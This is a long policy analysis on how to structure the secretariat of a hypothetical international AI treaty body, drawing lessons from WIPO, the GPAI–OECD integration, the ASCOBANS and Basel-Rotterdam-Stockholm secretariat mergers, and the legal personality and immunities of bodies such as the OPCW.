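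The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) gives its treaties stronger protection. Its 1967 founding convention gave one staff, the International Bureau, the administrative work of several "unions". A union is the group of states bound by a treaty, such as the Paris Convention on patents and trademarks or the Berne Convention on copyright.

Under the WIPO convention, a new Director General needs a two-thirds majority in the organisation's General Assembly and in the assemblies of both the Paris and Berne unions. The General Assembly adopts the budget for common expenses, but each union's assembly decides how much that union contributes, based on the union's interest in those expenses. The Director General drafts programmes and budgets and sends them to the relevant bodies of each union. The convention has no rule that stops staff who work for one union from seeing another's files.

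The newer unions have no veto of their own over the choice of head. An AI body that copied this arrangement would favour whichever sub-agreements came first. Giving every sub-agreement a veto would be fairer, but then a majority of the 15 compute parties could block the appointment of a head who serves all 60 states. The drafters could instead let the 15 choose only the chief inspector and have the full membership choose the overall head.

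### The absorption of the Global Partnership on AI

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) brings governments and experts together to work on AI policy. It used to have its own secretariat, which the OECD hosted under an agreement with Canada and France. The agreement was due to end in December 2023, and the members failed to negotiate a new one. They extended the old one for six months and set up a working group, which offered two options, according to a concept note by GPAI (2024). GPAI could keep its governing bodies and move its secretariat out of the OECD, or it could combine with the OECD's own AI work and keep its name.

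The members chose the second option in March 2024, and ministers announced it in New Delhi that July. Only the year before, they had promised to strengthen GPAI's "unique and independent identity", as they recalled in their declaration (GPAI, 2024).

The combined partnership had 44 member countries at its launch, according to the OECD (2024). All sit as equals in its main working body, the Plenary, which decides by consensus on the work programme, new members and the release of documents. Under the concept note, the Plenary has no part in choosing the head of staff, but nationals of every member will be eligible for posts. The Plenary approves the partnership's budget, but this is part of the overall OECD budget, on which non-OECD countries cannot vote. OECD rules govern finance and data protection.

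GPAI's members therefore lost their separate staff but kept a governing body, which they now share with OECD countries that had not belonged to GPAI. Any of these newcomers can hold up a decision by refusing consensus. The promise of equality may also be hard to enforce, because the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2024) records that the European Union approved the texts as "non-binding instruments".

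The partnership set the initial annual fee for members outside the OECD at €20,000, compared with earlier contributions of €54,000. The OECD's core budget now pays for most of the secretariat, so the lower fee does not mean that the work became 63% cheaper. GPAI's three national support centres, in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo, also remain outside the common budget. They can run their own projects under a related brand, so some practical work stayed separate.

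In February 2026 GPAI's co-chairs reported that ministers had praised the success of the integration (GPAI, 2026). This is weak evidence that the integration worked, because ministers who had agreed to it were unlikely to call it a failure.

Absorption can extend to a whole institution. In September 2026 the UN General Assembly voted to transfer all the staff, functions, property and obligations of the UN System Staff College to the UN's training institute, UNITAR, Kazinform reported. The combined institute is due to take a new name in January 2027, according to AZERTAC's *UN General Assembly backs creation of new learning institute under UN80 reforms*. Arete News' *U.N. training merger to cut staffing by 26% under UN80 reforms* (2026) describes a planned 26% cut in staff and savings of up to $7 million, but these figures are still forecasts.

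### Whether a merger is needed

Much of the consistency that supporters expect from mergers has to come from governments. The chemicals conferences adopted identical decisions before their staffs merged. If incident reporters and model evaluators used different definitions of a dangerous capability, a joint legal team would probably notice sooner, but the 60 parties to one agreement and the 40 to the other would still have to agree on the wording.

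Merging secretariats does reduce overheads, but shared services can provide much of the saving, since specialists don't need the same boss to share payroll and recruitment. A full merger saves more where the specialists' skills overlap. AI incident investigators and model testers both need to understand how models fail, so they could cover for one another. Data centre inspectors need to know about chips, power supplies and networks, so they would be harder to swap with either group.

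A single contact point would help in an emergency, particularly for a government with few AI specialists, but the secretariats could provide one through a common reporting desk without merging. A single contact point would help less with routine work if each government sends a different agency to each set of meetings. Von Moltke saw the same problem in environmental treaties, where the ministry responsible for one agreement often had little involvement in a related one.

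Environmental treaties also suggest that integration is harder if it is left until later. By 2001, von Moltke knew of only one full merger, between the Oslo and Paris conventions, and it took many years even though the two had identical members. More recently, governments dropped a draft resolution that many developing countries considered important for UNEP's role in coordinating treaties, according to Down To Earth's *UN Environmental Assembly drops resolution on strengthening UNEP Nairobi headquarters*. IISD's *UN80 Update Addresses Efforts to Reform Environmental Governance* (2026) reports that preliminary findings from the UN's current reform recommend more shared administration, but exploring consolidation only "where feasible". Drafters of AI agreements can avoid some of this resistance by agreeing on common services before separate offices exist.

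### What separation protects

The fear of losing expertise is reasonable, but drafters can deal with most of it by reserving posts and money for each subject. Differences in membership are a weak objection to a common staff, since WIPO and the IEA both work with such differences. Von Moltke's warning that a merger could drive away parties applies mainly to merging treaties. It would also apply to merging staff if a government, possibly the United States, refused to admit inspectors who worked for a UN body.

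Confidentiality is a better reason for separation. A joint head can ask for any file, and the administrators of a shared computer system can often open files without asking. A rule against sharing is therefore not enough to protect inspection records. The inspectors need their own system, run by administrators who answer to the chief inspector.

Members also need protection from a deadlock in the parent body. The IEA's budget rule helps with one kind of deadlock. The WIPO convention also keeps one of the organisation's budgets at the previous year's level if members do not adopt a new one in time. Neither rule provides money if governments stop paying.

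A separate governing body is useful when the parent wants to close a programme. In October 2026 the board of UNAIDS, the UN's joint programme on HIV and AIDS, rejected the Secretary-General's proposal to close it by the end of the year and chose to reform it instead, according to *UNAIDS Board Rejects ‘Sunsetting’, Opting Instead For Transformation* (Cullinan, 2026). If the compute parties gave up their own governing body, they would have no meeting of their own in which to reject such a proposal.

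### Keeping inspectors apart from promotion

Developing countries want help with AI as well as rules about it, so the parent body will probably fund training, equipment or access to models. This could compromise inspections if the same staff handled both. An official who needs a government's goodwill to run a training programme may be slow to accuse it of hiding a data centre, and one who arranges partnerships with AI companies should not have access to their rivals' secrets.

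Nuclear institutions have handled this conflict in different ways. The Nuclear Energy Agency exists to further the peaceful use of nuclear energy. Its statute also calls for checks that its joint projects remain peaceful, but leaves the organisation of these checks to a separate convention. Separate rules do not by themselves stop the same official from both promoting nuclear energy and running the checks. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps its inspectors in their own department, but under the same Director General as the staff who help countries use nuclear technology. The United States went further in 1974, when it abolished its Atomic Energy Commission, partly because critics thought one agency could not both promote and regulate nuclear power.

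An AI body, too, should separate its verification staff from the staff who promote AI use, though this alone does not require a separate organisation. No one should do both jobs, the chief inspector should report findings directly to the parties to the compute agreement, and promotion staff should have no access to inspection files. The head of the parent body should not be able to change a finding. Model evaluators need similar protection, because a programme that helps developers adopt AI has an interest in good test results.

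The information barrier between inspectors and incident staff needs one exception, because incident staff must hear quickly about any serious incident an inspector finds. The parties could agree in advance to use a brief notice that gives the type of incident and the action needed but leaves out the commercial details.

### Choosing an option for each agreement

Each option suits a different set of conditions.

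- **Independent secretariats:** a government whose participation is essential refuses to work through the parent body, or the members cannot protect their budget and files inside it.
- **One building:** the teams need to meet often, but each can afford its own administration and wants to keep it.
- **Shared services:** the members want their own head and secure files, but are too few to run a full office cheaply.
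- **One head over separate teams:** the subjects compete for attention and someone must set priorities, but the teams have different skills.
- **Joint secretariat:** most members belong to several of the agreements, the same specialists can serve them, and little of the information is secret.
- **Full absorption:** the memberships are the same, and the members trust the parent's governing body with the budget and the choice of head.

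In the invented example, incident reporting meets the conditions for full absorption because it has the same members as the convention. The parties should still reserve money for the reporting desk, which has to operate at night and during budget disputes.

Model evaluation suits a joint secretariat with the incident staff because the skills overlap. The 40 parties to the evaluation sub-agreement should decide its programme and adopt its budget under a rule like the IEA's. The secret test questions need restricted files, but they are too small a part of the work to justify a separate office.

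Shared services would suit the compute verification agreement if the United States and China both join the parent convention. Its 15 members would choose their own chief inspector, control their budget and keep their own computer system, while the parent body handled pay, travel and recruitment. If either country stayed out of the convention and refused to let the parent body's staff handle even the payroll, the 15 members would need an independent secretariat, despite the extra cost.

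## What mergers of treaty secretariats achieved

In 2001, von Moltke knew of only one full merger of treaty secretariats. Governments have since completed at least two more, and evaluators have examined both. In 2007, the staff of a parent convention took over the work of a small agreement on dolphins and porpoises. In 2012, the secretariats of three much larger conventions on chemicals and waste merged into one in Geneva. In both cases the treaties stayed legally separate, as sub-agreements would under most designs for an AI body.

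### The family of migratory species agreements

Governments opened the Convention on the Conservation of Migratory Species of Wild Animals (CMS) for signature in Bonn in 1979. Under this framework convention, the states along a migration route can conclude a narrower agreement for a particular group of animals. By January 2010 the convention had 113 parties, and Lee, Filgueira and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the current organization and activities of CMS*, counted seven binding agreements and 17 non-binding memoranda under it.

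Each binding agreement has its own parties, who meet regularly and agree on a budget. A state can join one of these agreements or sign a memorandum without joining the convention. About a quarter of the 30 governments that had signed the memorandum on Indian Ocean turtles did not belong to the convention.

The agreements get their staff in different ways. In 2010 the agreements on African-Eurasian waterbirds (AEWA) and European bats (EUROBATS) had their own secretariats in the same Bonn building as the convention's, and a common unit handled finance and administration. The agreement on small cetaceans in northern European seas (ASCOBANS) and a new one on gorillas relied on the convention's own staff. The agreements on albatrosses and petrels (ACAP), on Mediterranean and Black Sea cetaceans (ACCOBAMS) and on Wadden Sea seals had secretariats outside the UN, in Australia, Monaco and Germany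 respectively.

In the review by Lee and colleagues, the waterbird secretariat said it cooperated best with the bat and dolphin staff in its own building, mainly on computing and administration. It had a good relationship with the albatross agreement but thought its links with several other bird agreements could be better. Sharing a building seems to have helped more than working on similar animals. This is the staff's own opinion, but they had little reason to invent it. In an AI body, incident staff and model evaluators in different cities might cooperate less than one would expect from their overlapping skills.

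### Why ASCOBANS gave up its own secretariat

The parties to ASCOBANS first placed their secretariat at a marine mammal research unit in Britain in 1994. They moved it to Germany's nature conservation agency in Bonn in 1998, and from 2001 it shared UN premises with the staff of the Convention on Migratory Species (CMS). According to CMS's *Secretariat Arrangements for the ASCOBANS Agreement* (2009), the head of the ASCOBANS secretariat at that time reported to the head of the CMS secretariat on internal administration and to the ASCOBANS parties on the work programme.

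In 2006 the agreement ran into financial trouble. The parties adjourned their September meeting and reconvened on 12 December, when eight of the ten voted to merge the secretariats, IISD reported. None voted against, according to the convention's secretariat. The separate secretariat closed on 31 December. Supporters wanted to save money and hoped that a very small unit would work better inside a larger one.

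The convention's administrative unit already handled payroll and accounting for ASCOBANS, so the merger could not save much there, and savings had to come from the staff who worked on dolphins. The table uses staffing figures that Lee and colleagues collected, and the totals are simple sums.

| Post | 2006, before the merger | 2008, after it |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-level professional (UN grade P3) | Full time | None |
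| Junior coordinator (P2) | None | 75% |
| Convention's scientific officer (P4) | None | 15% |
| Convention's executive secretary (D1) | None | 3% |
| Assistant | Full time | 50% |
| Total | 2.0 posts | 1.43 posts |

Planned staff time fell by more than a quarter, mostly because the assistant's job became half-time. The change in seniority probably mattered as much. A junior coordinator replaced a full-time officer with some experience, and two senior people were supposed to supervise the coordinator for a small part of their week.

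### How much time the merged staff needed

The plan underestimated the work. It allotted 3% of the executive secretary's time, or about seven days a year, but CMS (2007) said in a progress report that November that he had already spent ten days on ASCOBANS and would probably reach twelve. The scientific officer's allowance rose from 15% to 20% within four months, and he exceeded the new figure by another 5 to 10%, which the secretariat called a conservative estimate.

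Some of this resulted from a hurried start. The old secretariat had not handed over its work properly, and the new one had to go back through the accounts for 2005 and 2006. It also spent time dealing with conservation groups that opposed the merger. But one problem arose because the parties, to save money, hired the coordinator and the assistant as consultants. Neither could use the UN's finance system, so they had to ask the convention's administrative unit how much remained in each budget line.

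The secretariat expected the extra hours to fall in 2008. Two years later it still reported that the executive secretary, the scientific officer and other staff often worked more on ASCOBANS than the budget allowed. Meanwhile, the convention's conference had insisted that any permanent arrangement must not cost the convention more. ASCOBANS paid for a fixed share of each person's time, so any hours beyond that share reduced the time staff had for the convention's other members.

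In return, the convention got a quarter of the junior coordinator's time as its marine mammals officer. In October 2007 she played a central part in organising negotiations on aquatic mammals in West Africa. The secretariat argued that this cost the convention nothing, because ASCOBANS's payments for the senior officers' time covered it. That seems fair as far as the budget goes, but it would be less fair if those officers were giving ASCOBANS far more time than it paid for.

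The same thing could happen to an AI body. Suppose the 15 parties to the invented compute agreement pay for 3% of the overall head's time, but a dispute over access to one data centre takes up 10% of the head's time for a year. The other 45 governments would lose some of the time they are paying for to an inspection they never agreed to. A record of the head's hours would let the parties see this and correct the payments the following year.

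### What evaluators and members concluded

The parties had asked for an independent evaluation in mid-2008, and UNEP's evaluation unit carried it out with Dutch funding. For *Management Study of the “New Arrangements for the ASCOBANS Secretariat (2007-2009)”*, Kurukulasuriya and Kitakule-Mukungu (2008) sent a questionnaire to 38 people closely involved with the agreement and received 19 replies. They also held interviews and studied the official documents.

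Everyone who replied thought the benefits of the merger had not been realised, though most supported the new arrangement or took no side. Several harshly criticised the leadership. The evaluators attributed this mainly to bad relations between a few key people. They concluded that the merger had brought some benefits, citing a long list of completed activities and better contacts with other organisations. They said they had checked all opinions, particularly negative ones, against other evidence. That was sensible after such a quarrel, but UNEP provided both secretariats, and an outside evaluator might have checked the positive opinions just as carefully.

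The evaluators found the merged arrangement "somewhat cheaper" but thought it had too few staff, and they costed five remedies. Staff for 2009 would cost $175,450 under the existing plan. Four of the remedies would raise this to between $215,720 and $298,121, an increase of 23% to 70%. The fifth kept the same budget and gave the coordinator more hours by taking them from the senior adviser. So at least part of the saving came from paying for less work, which the budget alone would not show.

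The parties discussed the evaluation in September 2009 and kept the same staff for another three years. They expected the merger to work better once the early difficulties were over, and they asked for a second evaluation in 2011.

Belgium, Finland, Germany and the Netherlands ran that review themselves, again with a questionnaire to the parties. The advisory committee's report records that the parties were now content, believed they were getting value for money from a hard-working secretariat, and wanted no changes (ASCOBANS, 2011). Denmark's delegate, however, said that the agreement had had a perfectly satisfactory secretariat before the merger, that the period straight after it had been unsatisfactory, and that the new secretariat was only now reaching the earlier standard.

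Her remark is one delegate's opinion, but it fits the earlier evidence and does not really contradict the others. By her account, members waited about four years to regain what they had lost, and then had it with fewer staff. A conservation group's representative at the meeting called that level of performance a significant achievement given the reduced resources. Whether the trade-off was worthwhile depends on how much four years of poor performance mattered. They probably did less harm to a dolphin research programme than they would to an office meant to warn governments about AI incidents.

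The same committee meeting discussed a less obvious risk of shared administration. UNEP pooled the euros of several organisations and could not track each one's balance, so it divided exchange losses according to the contributions each had paid in over the years. In 2010 the euro fell by 6% against the dollar, which cost ASCOBANS 48% of its fund balance in dollar terms. The loss came from sharing UNEP's accounts, not from the merger. ASCOBANS had moved its budget from dollars to euros to avoid such losses, as the Danish delegate complained.

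### The agreements that stayed outside

ACAP, the albatross agreement, took the opposite course and runs its secretariat without UNEP's staff or accounts. The agreement entered into force in 2004, and Australia hosts the secretariat in Hobart, Tasmania. In 2010 the secretariat's only employee was its executive secretary, and contractors did the rest of the work.

ACAP's circumstances suggest several possible reasons for staying independent, though its members may have had others. Australia offered to host its secretariat, and it did not face the sort of financial emergency that pushed ASCOBANS into the merger. Hobart is also a practical location for its work. Fishing lines kill large numbers of albatrosses, so much of ACAP's work involves fisheries organisations, and the commission that manages fishing in Antarctic waters has its headquarters in Hobart. An office in Bonn would have been close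 to other wildlife officials but far from that commission.

The budgets that Lee and colleagues collected allow a rough comparison.

| Agreement | Staff | Core budget | Share for conservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCOBANS | The convention's staff | €534,494 (2007–09) | Under 1%, plus any surplus |
| EUROBATS | Its own, within UNEP | €1,276,029 (2007–10) | None |
| ACCOBAMS | Its own, outside UNEP | €666,000 (2008–10) | 35% |
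| ACAP | Its own, outside UNEP | A$1,986,000 (2007–09) | About 23% |

The independent agreements had far more money left for conservation, but not necessarily because they were more efficient. Monaco, which hosted ACCOBAMS, paid the salaries of its executive secretary and another employee, as well as its rent and equipment. ACAP's budget was roughly twice that of ASCOBANS at the exchange rates of the time. ASCOBANS had a surplus of €67,000 in 2007–09 that went partly to conservation, although Lee and colleagues doubted that this would continue if ASCOBANS left the convention's secretariat.

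A government that hosts an AI office could make a similar difference by paying the salaries of the inspectors' administrative staff. A separate office for the 15 compute parties might then cost them less than a share in a joint one. But the inspectors would depend on one country, which is a greater concern for them than it was for Monaco's dolphin experts.

### The Future Shape review

The merger of one small secretariat raised the question of what to do with the rest. In December 2008 the convention's conference began a review known as "Future Shape". Lee and colleagues wrote the review's first report, which set out the strengths and weaknesses of the existing system. In September 2009 the ASCOBANS parties put off a permanent decision on their secretariat until they knew the review's outcome.

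The report gives good arguments for a central staff when an agreement is new or poor. The gorilla agreement expected its members to contribute €54,000 over three years, against an estimated budget of €1,083,260, but none of the contributions had arrived when the report appeared. Its parent convention covered €113,123 of staff costs, and without that help the agreement would hardly have functioned. Its staff called the arrangement the "optimum solution".

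But the convention's secretariat had only about 20 full-time posts, and it was already helping to run most of the 17 memoranda. Work on the saiga, a Central Asian antelope, suffered when the post of agreements officer was vacant in 2007 and 2008. Lee and colleagues warned that stretching a small staff can hide how much money the agreements need. It may also keep the agreements from expanding, because nobody has time to recruit new members or start new projects. Those running the memorandum on West African elephants feared that a merger in the name of streamlining would undermine what they had achieved.

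Much of this evidence comes from questionnaires filled in by secretariat staff, who have an interest in protecting their jobs. Their complaint about stretched resources is still credible, because the figures for working time on ASCOBANS support it.

The review produced three options rather than one recommendation. According to IISD (2011), a working group of governments agreed on the options in February 2011 and sent them to the convention's next conference. The parties met in Bergen that November and chose to cooperate more closely in gradual steps. The waterbird and bat agreements kept their own secretariats, and ASCOBANS stayed with the convention's secretariat. The other Bonn agreements had five years to observe the merged staff and did not follow ASCOBANS's example.

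### Ten years to a single chemicals secretariat

The three chemicals conventions were much slower to merge their secretariats. The Basel Convention covers hazardous waste, the Rotterdam Convention covers trade in dangerous chemicals, and the Stockholm Convention covers pollutants that persist in the environment. Most of their members belong to all three. UNEP ran the Basel and Stockholm secretariats in Geneva. It ran the Rotterdam secretariat jointly with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), which housed part of that secretariat's staff in Rome.

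Discussions began in UNEP's governing council in 2002. In 2005 the parties to each convention asked for studies on cooperation. A proposal to appoint a joint head failed in 2006, and governments instead set up a working group of 45 government representatives, 15 from each convention. The group met in Helsinki, Vienna and Rome between March 2007 and March 2008. It started with principles and a study of possible benefits, and recommended shared services and joint management functions only at its last meeting.

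The three conferences adopted those recommendations in matching decisions in 2008 and 2009. The shared services, which included legal advice, computing and fundraising, were interim at first. The Bali conferences of February 2010 made them permanent and agreed to a joint head for two years, paid for by voluntary contributions from donors. Governments found this much easier to accept than the 2006 plan because they had already tried the services and could let the post lapse if they disliked the result.

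The last steps went faster. The joint head, Jim Willis, a former US Environmental Protection Agency official, took up his post in April 2011, too late to give that year's conferences a plan for reorganising the staff. The conferences therefore asked him to consult governments through their bureaux and complete the change by the end of 2012. He published a plan in December 2011. Only six parties commented (counting the European Union and its members as one), and the new secretariat began work in February 2012.

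Willis's plan replaced the separate teams for each convention with four branches, for administration, the conventions' operations, technical assistance and scientific support. Staff in any branch could work on all three treaties. By the time the conferences were due to consider the full organisational plan, in April and May 2013, staff had worked under it for more than a year and it would have been awkward to go back.

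Drafters of an AI treaty could likewise have the agreements share services for a trial period before the governing bodies vote on merging further. In the invented example, the 40 parties to the evaluation agreement would see how well the common legal and computing teams worked before accepting a joint secretariat.

### The review of 2013

The parties had also asked for an evaluation in time for the 2013 conferences. The evaluation offices of UNEP and FAO commissioned it from two consultants, who worked from March to August 2012. *Review of the arrangements adopted pursuant to the “Synergies Decisions”* (Risby and Amador, 2013) drew on documents, interviews held mostly by telephone or Skype, a questionnaire sent to the parties, and visits to Brazil, the Czech Republic and Uruguay.

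The timing made their task almost impossible. Their instructions covered the joint services of 2008 to 2011, but the single secretariat replaced those services just before their work began. They stopped collecting evidence on 31 August 2012, when the new secretariat was about seven months old. They admitted that the interviews and the questionnaire had not covered enough developing countries.

The best-known figure in the review is a saving of between $2,281,532 and $2,552,498 for 2012 and 2013, which the secretariat estimated itself. Risby and Amador could not check it against a baseline, a record of what the same work had cost before, so nobody can tell how much of the saving came from the merger.

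Members had no reason to expect lower bills, because the conferences had agreed that the reorganisation would be cost-neutral. The adopted budgets would stay the same, and any savings would go towards helping countries, especially developing ones, carry out the conventions. *Lessons Learned from the BRS Conventions Synergies Process* (Boljkovac, Schally and Dodds, 2026) reports that the secretariat mostly shared and redefined existing posts and made no large cuts.

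The savings are harder to trace. Risby and Amador recommended that all the resources saved should go to efficiency and to work in individual countries, but they gave no account of money that had already reached those countries. They found that the reorganisation and a lack of funds had delayed the joint work programme that the savings were meant to support. Governments that promise to redirect savings need a separate budget line that shows the transfer, because the money can otherwise go to the ordinary costs of the office.

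Risby and Amador also thought that the merger had created the conditions for more consistent policy and had made the secretariat more transparent and accountable. The secretariat was writing standard procedures for the combined staff. They judged it too early to say whether the new structure served the parties better or more cheaply.

Within countries, they found moderate progress on committees that bring different ministries together, but little sign that governments had aligned their laws. Even that progress was hard to credit to the merger, since Brazil and Uruguay, for example, had started coordinating their ministries several years before the conferences decided anything. Different ministries therefore still handled related treaties, as von Moltke had pointed out, despite the merged office in Geneva.

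The most serious complaint was that the reorganisation left people out. It did not include the Rotterdam staff in Rome, and Willis's team did not properly involve or consult them when it prepared the plan. The regional centres, which train officials and pass on technology, had also played little part. Other UN agencies and the World Bank generally saw the project as an internal matter for the secretariats. An AI body whose evaluators work in national testing institutes could make the same mistake if it merged its headquarters staff and left the evaluators out.

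### The reviews of 2016

Risby and Amador advised governments to repeat the exercise in 2016, after two full budget periods, and the conferences largely followed that advice. Moore Stephens, a British consultancy, won the contract for the work through a competition in January 2016. According to BRS Conventions' *2017 Review of arrangements*, the consultants interviewed 100 people between February and September, including 80% of the members of the three bureaux, and received about 150 replies to online surveys. They reviewed the cooperation between the conventions and, separately, how the secretariat was organised. They made 40 recommendations across the two reviews.

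This design was better than that of 2012 because the single secretariat had been running for four years and the evaluators came from outside the UN. However, the evaluators' independence was limited because the committee overseeing them included the conventions' executive secretaries, whose own management was under review, alongside the presidents of the three conferences. Interviews and surveys are also more useful for measuring satisfaction than for measuring an office's costs.

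The forty recommendations could reflect deep problems or many minor improvements, so their number is weak evidence of how well the merger worked. The conferences' request for a report on the Rotterdam staff in Rome is more informative. Risby and Amador had urged governments in 2013 to settle how the Geneva and Rome offices should work together, and governments were still looking for an answer three years later. A merger that covers only the staff at one host institution can leave it unclear how they should work with staff at another. If the hypothetical evaluation agreement hired some of its staff through a national laboratory and others through the UN, its parties would need to decide from the start who could give instructions to both.

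### The proposal to copy the model

The chemicals merger has recently become an example for a much wider reform. The UN launched the UN80 initiative in 2025 to cut costs, review its tasks and consider changes to its structure. Writing for the sustainable development organisation Stakeholder Forum, Boljkovac and colleagues propose extending the chemicals model to the biodiversity conventions that UNEP administers and then to selected others.

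The paper makes a strong case for the merger, though it is an advocate's case. It says that the merger removed duplicate legal, computing and finance work, let experts learn from one another, and made each convention less vulnerable to a sudden loss of funds. It adds that holding the conferences together saved small delegations from preparing for several meetings on similar subjects, and that employing one head was much cheaper than employing three. These claims are plausible, and the saving on salaries is almost certainly real, but the paper gives no figures for them.

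Boljkovac and colleagues credit the merger process with making help to countries more coherent, partly through 23 regional centres, but Risby and Amador had found that those centres were hardly involved by 2012. Their involvement may well have improved over the following 14 years. However, the centres also serve the Basel and Stockholm conventions in their own right, and they might have grown without a merged secretariat.

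According to one footnote, which may be more useful to a designer than the main argument, the joint approach was unwieldy in the interim period before the secretariats merged and worked only under a single executive head. If so, shared services can fail when several heads have equal claims on the same lawyers and computer staff. The Bonn agreements shared administrative services for years without such trouble, but the heads of their smaller secretariats answered to the convention's head on internal administration. An AI body could put one manager in charge of shared services, with clear rules on whose requests come first, and still let the compute parties choose their own chief inspector.

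The biodiversity treaties would be harder to combine than the chemicals ones. UNEP provides the secretariats of the Convention on Biological Diversity in Montreal, the convention on trade in endangered species (CITES) in Geneva and the migratory species convention in Bonn. The chemicals staff, by contrast, were mostly in one city before anyone proposed merging them. Moving hundreds of people, or managing them across three cities, would reduce the savings from a merger, and Canada and Germany would have reason to resist losing an office.

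Mergers are also difficult when treaties have different members. The United States belongs to CITES but never joined the Convention on Biological Diversity, so a joint budget could lead to disputes over whether a government is paying for a treaty it rejected. Separate accounts would help, but the ASCOBANS experience shows how easily staff funded by one treaty end up working on another. The UN's preliminary findings supported consolidation only where feasible, which seems more realistic than a general plan to copy the Geneva model.

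### How far two cases can guide a designer

Neither merger had a control group of similar secretariats that stayed separate by chance to show what would have happened otherwise. ASCOBANS merged because it was in financial trouble, and it might have recovered or collapsed on its own. Comparing it with ACCOBAMS cannot settle this because Monaco paid so much of ACCOBAMS's costs. The three chemicals conventions chose to merge after years of preparation, and most of their members belonged to all three. Governments that prepare so carefully may get good results from almost any arrangement.

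The two cases are still enough to show that treaties can share staff without losing their legal independence, since ASCOBANS and the chemicals conventions kept theirs after the mergers. They offer little evidence about secrecy, because a dolphin survey and a list of banned pesticides do not need the protection that an inspector's notes on a company's data centre would.

There is also fairly good evidence that merging secretariats is disruptive. One merger took three weeks to arrange and the other took ten years, but both disrupted the work they were supposed to improve, for ordinary reasons such as missing handovers, new procedures and staff who were busy reorganising. An AI body that merged existing offices would very likely have the same problems.

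The size of the savings from these mergers remains unknown. The ASCOBANS evaluators found a small saving that came with fewer hours of work, and the chemicals secretariat estimated a larger saving that nobody could verify. Neither case gives a finance ministry grounds to expect that a merged AI secretariat would cut its contribution by a particular percentage.

The founders could help future evaluators by collecting data from the start. In the invented example, the three groups of parties could record from the first year how many hours each agreement takes, how long staff need to answer a government's request, and what each service costs. They could also ask every member the same few questions each year, including members that oppose closer integration. If the incident and evaluation staff later merged while the compute inspectors stayed separate, the inspectors' figures would provide a comparison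 over the same period. The comparison would be rough because inspection is different work, but none was available for the chemicals conventions in 2012. The governing bodies should choose the evaluator and keep the head of the secretariat off the committee that oversees the evaluation.

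## Giving the body legal personality and a host

Even if the 15 parties to the hypothetical compute agreement choose their own chief inspector, someone has to sign the inspectors' contracts, rent their computers and answer in court when a company sues. Unless the agreement creates a body with legal personality to do this, a host institution will have to, and it will usually bear the legal risk as well.

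A body can have legal personality under international law and under the national law of its host state, the country where it has its offices. International personality lets it make agreements with governments and bring claims against them. National personality lets it open a bank account, lease a building and go to court. A charity registered in Geneva has only national personality. A treaty can provide for both, although courts in some countries, including Britain, generally need national legislation before they recognise an international body.

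### The UN's claim for a murdered mediator

Most lawyers still start with the International Court of Justice's *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949) when they consider an international body's legal personality. The case arose after gunmen in Jerusalem killed Folke Bernadotte, a Swedish diplomat mediating for the United Nations, in September 1948. The UN wanted compensation, but its Charter did not settle whether the organisation could claim any, so the General Assembly asked the Court.

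The Court noted that members had given the UN its own organs, special duties and a right to their assistance. It reasoned that the UN could not carry out those duties if 58 or more foreign ministries had to act together every time, so the members must have given it the capacity to bring claims itself. More generally, the Court held that an organisation has whatever powers are essential to its duties, even if its founding treaty does not list them. Lawyers call these implied powers.

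The judges agreed unanimously that the UN could claim for its own losses, and decided by 11 votes to 4 that it could also claim for the harm to the victim. The Court reasoned that an agent who had to rely on his own government for protection might lose his independence. It wanted agents to feel equally safe whether their countries were strong or weak, and whether or not those countries sympathised with the mission. An AI inspector could easily be in this position, since companies in her own country may have an interest in what she finds.

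Israel had not yet joined the UN, so the Court also had to decide whether a non-member could ignore the organisation's legal personality. It held that fifty states, "representing the vast majority of the members of the international community", could create a body that everyone had to recognise as a legal person. An AI convention could not count on the same treatment. Its 60 parties would be less than a third of the UN's 193 members, and the compute agreement would have only 15. A government outside the agreement could argue that the inspectorate did not exist in law, which would matter if an inspector passed through that country or stored data there.

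### What treaty conferences can do without a clause

Few environmental treaties describe their governing bodies as organisations, yet these bodies regularly make agreements with outsiders. Churchill and Ulfstein (2000) gave the best-known explanation in *Autonomous institutional arrangements in multilateral environmental agreements*. They argued that a conference of the parties, together with its secretariat and committees, is less than a traditional international organisation but more than a series of diplomatic meetings. It is distinct from its member states and has its own powers, some of which it can use in dealings with outsiders.

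The Institut de Droit International's *Statut et fonctions des assemblées des Etats parties à un traité* (2023) likewise accepts that conferences may have implied powers and can enter into arrangements with states and organisations. The climate conference has gone further by concluding binding agreements and creating the Green Climate Fund, which has its own legal personality (Sakowsky Ediboglu, *The Legal Personality of the Conference of Parties*, 2023).

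But lawyers still disagree about the legal nature of these conferences, as *Conferences of the Parties beyond International Environmental Law* acknowledges, and a landlord will not want to sign a lease that depends on a disputed theory. The parties to the Kyoto Protocol faced this problem with their Adaptation Fund, which pays for projects in developing countries. In December 2008 they decided that the fund's board needed legal capacity to contract with those countries directly. The board obtained it in February 2011, when a German law passed for the purpose took effect. A single sentence in a treaty can avoid such a delay, so the drafters of an AI convention have little reason to rely on implied powers.

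### Personality granted by treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has inspected weapons stores and factories since 1997. Article VIII gives the OPCW the legal capacity it needs in the territory of every party. The OPCW works out the details in agreements with individual governments, above all the Netherlands, where it is based.

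A headquarters agreement, or host-state agreement, usually grants an organisation privileges and immunities. Privileges are exemptions from ordinary rules, such as taxes and some visa requirements. Immunities protect the organisation and its staff from the local courts and police, who may not enter the premises or search the archives without permission.

The Chemical Weapons Convention protects inspectors through its own verification annex instead of leaving their protection to these later agreements. The annex gives an inspection team much the same protection as diplomats. The inspected country may not arrest the inspectors or read their papers, and their samples and approved equipment are also protected. The OPCW's Director-General can lift an inspector's immunity from the courts if the immunity would obstruct justice and lifting it would not harm the convention.

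A compute inspectorate would need almost exactly this. The main drawback is the time it takes. Governments signed the convention in January 1993, and it entered into force more than four years later.

### A secretariat that acts through its host

The environmental treaties that UNEP administers do without most of this. UNEP is part of the UN and has no separate legal personality. When the CITES secretariat hires an official or rents a hall, the UN is normally the contracting party, and the head of the secretariat acts within the authority delegated by UNEP's Executive Director.

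The greatest advantage of this arrangement for a small AI body is the UN's legal standing. UN staff have immunity for their official acts under a 1946 convention to which both the United States and China are parties. A UN official working on AI incidents would have that protection in either country, even if neither had joined the AI convention. The immunity would not oblige either country to let the official into a data centre.

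The disadvantage of using a host is dependence on its rules and lawyers. The treaty's parties can approve a project, but they cannot sign the contract for it or compel the host to sign.

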